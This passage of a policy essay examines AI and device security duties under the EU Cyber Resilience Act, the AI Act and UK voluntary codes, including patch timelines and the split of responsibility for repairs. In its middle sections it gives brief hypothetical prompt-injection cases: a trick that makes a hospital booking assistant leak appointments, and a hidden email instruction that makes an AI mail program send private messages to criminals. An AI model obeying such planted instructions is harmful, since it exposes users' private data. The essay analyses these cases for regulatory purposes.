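The time between a patch and the first attack was shrinking before AI could do much of the work of writing attacks. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that for flaws that attackers exploited, the average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. In August 2025, the researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported that their AI system could turn a published vulnerability into a working attack in 10 to 15 minutes for about a dollar. They tested it on a small number of flaws in open-source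 software, where anyone can read the fix, so closed firmware would probably take longer. They did not measure how often criminals use such tools.

AI can also speed up repair. In the final of a DARPA competition that month, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and wrote working patches for 43 of them. They took about 45 minutes on average. By July 2026, the European Commission was citing the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier AI models as a reason to implement the Cyber Resilience Act quickly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*.

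Attackers' speed matters most for devices that get updates slowly. If cameras take a week to install an update and attackers need two weeks to prepare, most owners are safe. If attackers need only 15 minutes, every camera is exposed for most of that week.

If a camera never gets updates and has five years of use left, a two-week delay before the first attack protects it for less than 1% of that time. The lower cost of attacks matters more for such cameras. An expert might not have spent two weeks on an obscure model with 3,000 owners, but a criminal might spend a dollar to attack it with AI tools. Those tools could write a patch just as cheaply, but if the manufacturer has closed, nobody may be able to sign or deliver it.

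This strengthens the case for duties that apply before sale. A unique password still protects a camera after its manufacturer stops providing updates.

### Who has to carry out the repair

The Cyber Resilience Act makes the manufacturer, the company whose name is on the box, responsible for flaws in the camera. This includes flaws in parts it bought from someone else, so the owner doesn't have to find out who made the faulty part. If the flaw is in a video library, the manufacturer has to tell whoever maintains the library and deal with the problem in its own product. If it writes a fix, it has to share the fix with the maintainer.

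Responsibility for the hospital's booking assistant is less clear. Suppose one company trained the base model, a second fine-tuned it and built the assistant, and the hospital runs it. When a patient reports the short-story trick, the hospital can restrict the assistant's access to records that day. The second company can add a filter or fine-tune the model again within a week. The base model's developer could train its next model to resist such tricks, but the hospital might wait a year for it. Each could reasonably say that one of the others should act.

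Under ETSI's AI standard, the first two companies are developers and the hospital is a system operator. Any of them might also be a data custodian, the third role. Developers must provide updates where possible, and operators must pass them on. Developers also need contingency plans for when they can't provide an update, and must warn the hospital about threats they can't resolve. But the standard doesn't specify which of the two developers has to act first.

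Dividing the duties makes sense because the base model's developer doesn't know that the hospital has connected the assistant to patient records, and the hospital can't retrain the model. Similarly, no single company could have repaired a laptop against Spectre, a flaw in its processor. Intel wrote the microcode updates, but computer makers and operating system companies had to distribute many of them, and programmers elsewhere had to change their own software.

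A law could still make one organisation answer to the customer, as the laptop's maker does, and let it recover costs from its suppliers. For the booking assistant, the obvious choice is the second company, because it chose the base model and designed the connection to the hospital's records. If it can't get the model repaired, it can switch to another model or remove the feature that leaks the appointments. This would be harsh on a small company that depends on a much larger developer, so the developer should at least have to accept the small company's reports and answer them within a fixed time.

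### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers "products with digital elements", which means most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess security risks before selling a product, deliver it with secure default settings, and handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* still gave the 2027 date in late November 2026.

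The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month. Manufacturers submit reports through one platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

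These duties also apply to products sold before September 2026. Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that they continue after a product's support period ends, so a manufacturer may have to report an attack on a flaw that it no longer has to fix. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

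Suppose criminals hide an instruction in an email that makes an AI mail program send them a customer's private messages. The program's manufacturer would probably have to report this, even though nobody knows how to remove the flaw, because a malicious person has used it to breach a user's security. If a researcher had found the same trick in good faith, the manufacturer would have no duty to report it. The 14-day deadline for the final report is less useful here, because a measure that only reduces the risk also counts. The manufacturer could add a filter and send its final report while the underlying flaw remained.

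#### Which AI systems count as products

Much of AI may fall outside the Act. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* quotes the Commission's July 2026 guidance that software which "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" is not a product on that basis alone. A chatbot that people use only through a website therefore seems to be outside the Act. However, Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that a remote service counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions. If a company sells a smart speaker that sends questions to its own hosted model, the Act should cover both the speaker and the model.

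Free and open-source software also falls outside the Act if nobody makes money from it. A developer that gives away a model's weights without a commercial purpose may therefore have no duties, although copies of those weights are the hardest to correct. It is also arguable whether a file of weights counts as software by itself. But a company that puts those weights into a product and sells it becomes responsible for the whole product.

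### The AI Act's security duty and its new dates

The EU's other relevant law, the AI Act, places its strictest duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in products. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance, including through poisoned data and adversarial inputs.

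Some products, such as a program that employers install to rank job applicants, fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act treats such a product as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary level of protection. The manufacturer must meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately. Its risk assessment must also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, so securing only the ordinary software isn't enough to satisfy Article 15.

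This arrangement saves companies from proving the same thing twice, but it doesn't settle how much resistance to attack is enough. It also doesn't help with products outside the Cyber Resilience Act, such as medical devices.

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, regardless of when the standards appear. The Omnibus also added a provision aligning the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act. That provision has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, but the high-risk duties start later.

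| Rules | Who has to follow them | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that provide the models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of hardware and software | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses such as recruitment | Mainly providers of the systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Manufacturers, with some duties for importers and retailers | 11 December 2027 |
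| AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Mainly providers of the systems | 2 August 2028 |
| UK AI code and ETSI's AI standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Voluntary |

As the first row shows, some AI security duties already bind companies in the EU. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect those models and the computers they run on. This mainly guards against theft and tampering, and does little for a customer who wants a flaw repaired.

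The AI Act applies to high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This protects companies from having to rebuild old systems immediately. It could also discourage repair, because a provider might worry that replacing a flawed model would count as a significant change and make the system subject to all the new duties. A rule that clearly exempted security repairs would avoid this.

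The hospital's booking assistant might not be covered by either law, because patients use it through a website and booking appointments isn't obviously a high-risk use. The hospital would still have to protect patients' records under data protection law, but no one would have a specific duty to repair the model.

### Whether to make AI security duties binding now

Britain has kept its AI security requirements voluntary. In the government's 2025 response to its consultation, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised binding rules for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", but no such law was in force by autumn 2026. DSIT decided against making the security code compulsory "based on the scale of support" for its plan. That isn't a strong reason, because the consultation asked whether people agreed with a voluntary code leading to a global standard. Someone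 who preferred a law, or wanted one later, might still have said yes.

Experience with connected devices supports acting sooner. After three years of a voluntary code, only about a fifth of the manufacturers that Panesar and colleagues checked had even published a way to report flaws. Buyers of AI systems, like buyers of cameras, can't easily tell which products are secure. Waiting may also do more harm with AI, because a later law can still improve new cameras, but a developer can't take back flawed weights it has already published.

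A law could also set duties that developers can meet without solving prompt injection or finding better ways to test or retrain models. It could require them to publish a contact for reports, state how long they will support a model, give notice before changing or withdrawing it, and report attacks on their products. The EU's reporting duty already works this way, since a company can send a warning within 24 hours without knowing how to fix the flaw.

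The EU's experience also supports waiting. The EU passed the AI Act before the technical standards were ready, then had to postpone the high-risk duties, some by 16 months. Companies that had prepared for the original date spent money earlier than they needed to. If the UK made ETSI's requirement to withstand attacks compulsory now, courts or regulators would have to decide how much resistance is enough, because the standard doesn't specify it. The UK wrote its device law only after several years of experience with a code and a European standard, while ETSI's AI standard is a year old.

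Binding rules could also be ineffective. The device law led more manufacturers to publish policies, but nobody has shown that it reduced infections. AI developers might likewise write good documents without changing their models. Each new duty also costs a small developer more, relative to its income, than a large one. And if Britain wrote its own rules, companies would have to follow them alongside the EU's two laws, which device manufacturers already complained about.

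These objections are much stronger against duties about a model's behaviour than against duties to publish information and answer reports. It would therefore be reasonable to make a few of the checkable duties binding now, using the EU's deadlines where possible, and to leave resistance to attack in the voluntary standard until assessors can measure it. This would not guarantee secure AI, but the cost would be modest and buyers could compare support periods.

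Better evidence could change this judgement. Researchers could check every year whether a few hundred AI companies have a contact for reporting flaws, an end date for support and a policy on model changes, as Panesar and colleagues do for device makers. If most companies adopted these without a law, there would be little reason to pass one, but the case for a voluntary approach would be much weaker if adoption stayed near the level seen under the early device code.

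The stronger duties need a different test. Several independent laboratories could assess the same AI systems without seeing each other's results, and wait a year to see which systems attackers broke into. If the laboratories agreed, and the systems they passed suffered fewer successful attacks than those they failed, a legislator could reasonably make their assessment compulsory. If the laboratories often disagreed, a company's compliance would depend on which one it hired.

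The EU's reporting platform could provide some of the missing data on attacks if ENISA published how many reports involved AI products, how long repairs took, and how often a flaw was exploited again after repair. A higher rate of repeat attacks on AI products than on cameras and routers would suggest that filters and fine-tuning were mostly hiding flaws. Legislators would then have more reason to restrict what AI systems may do than to require faster updates.
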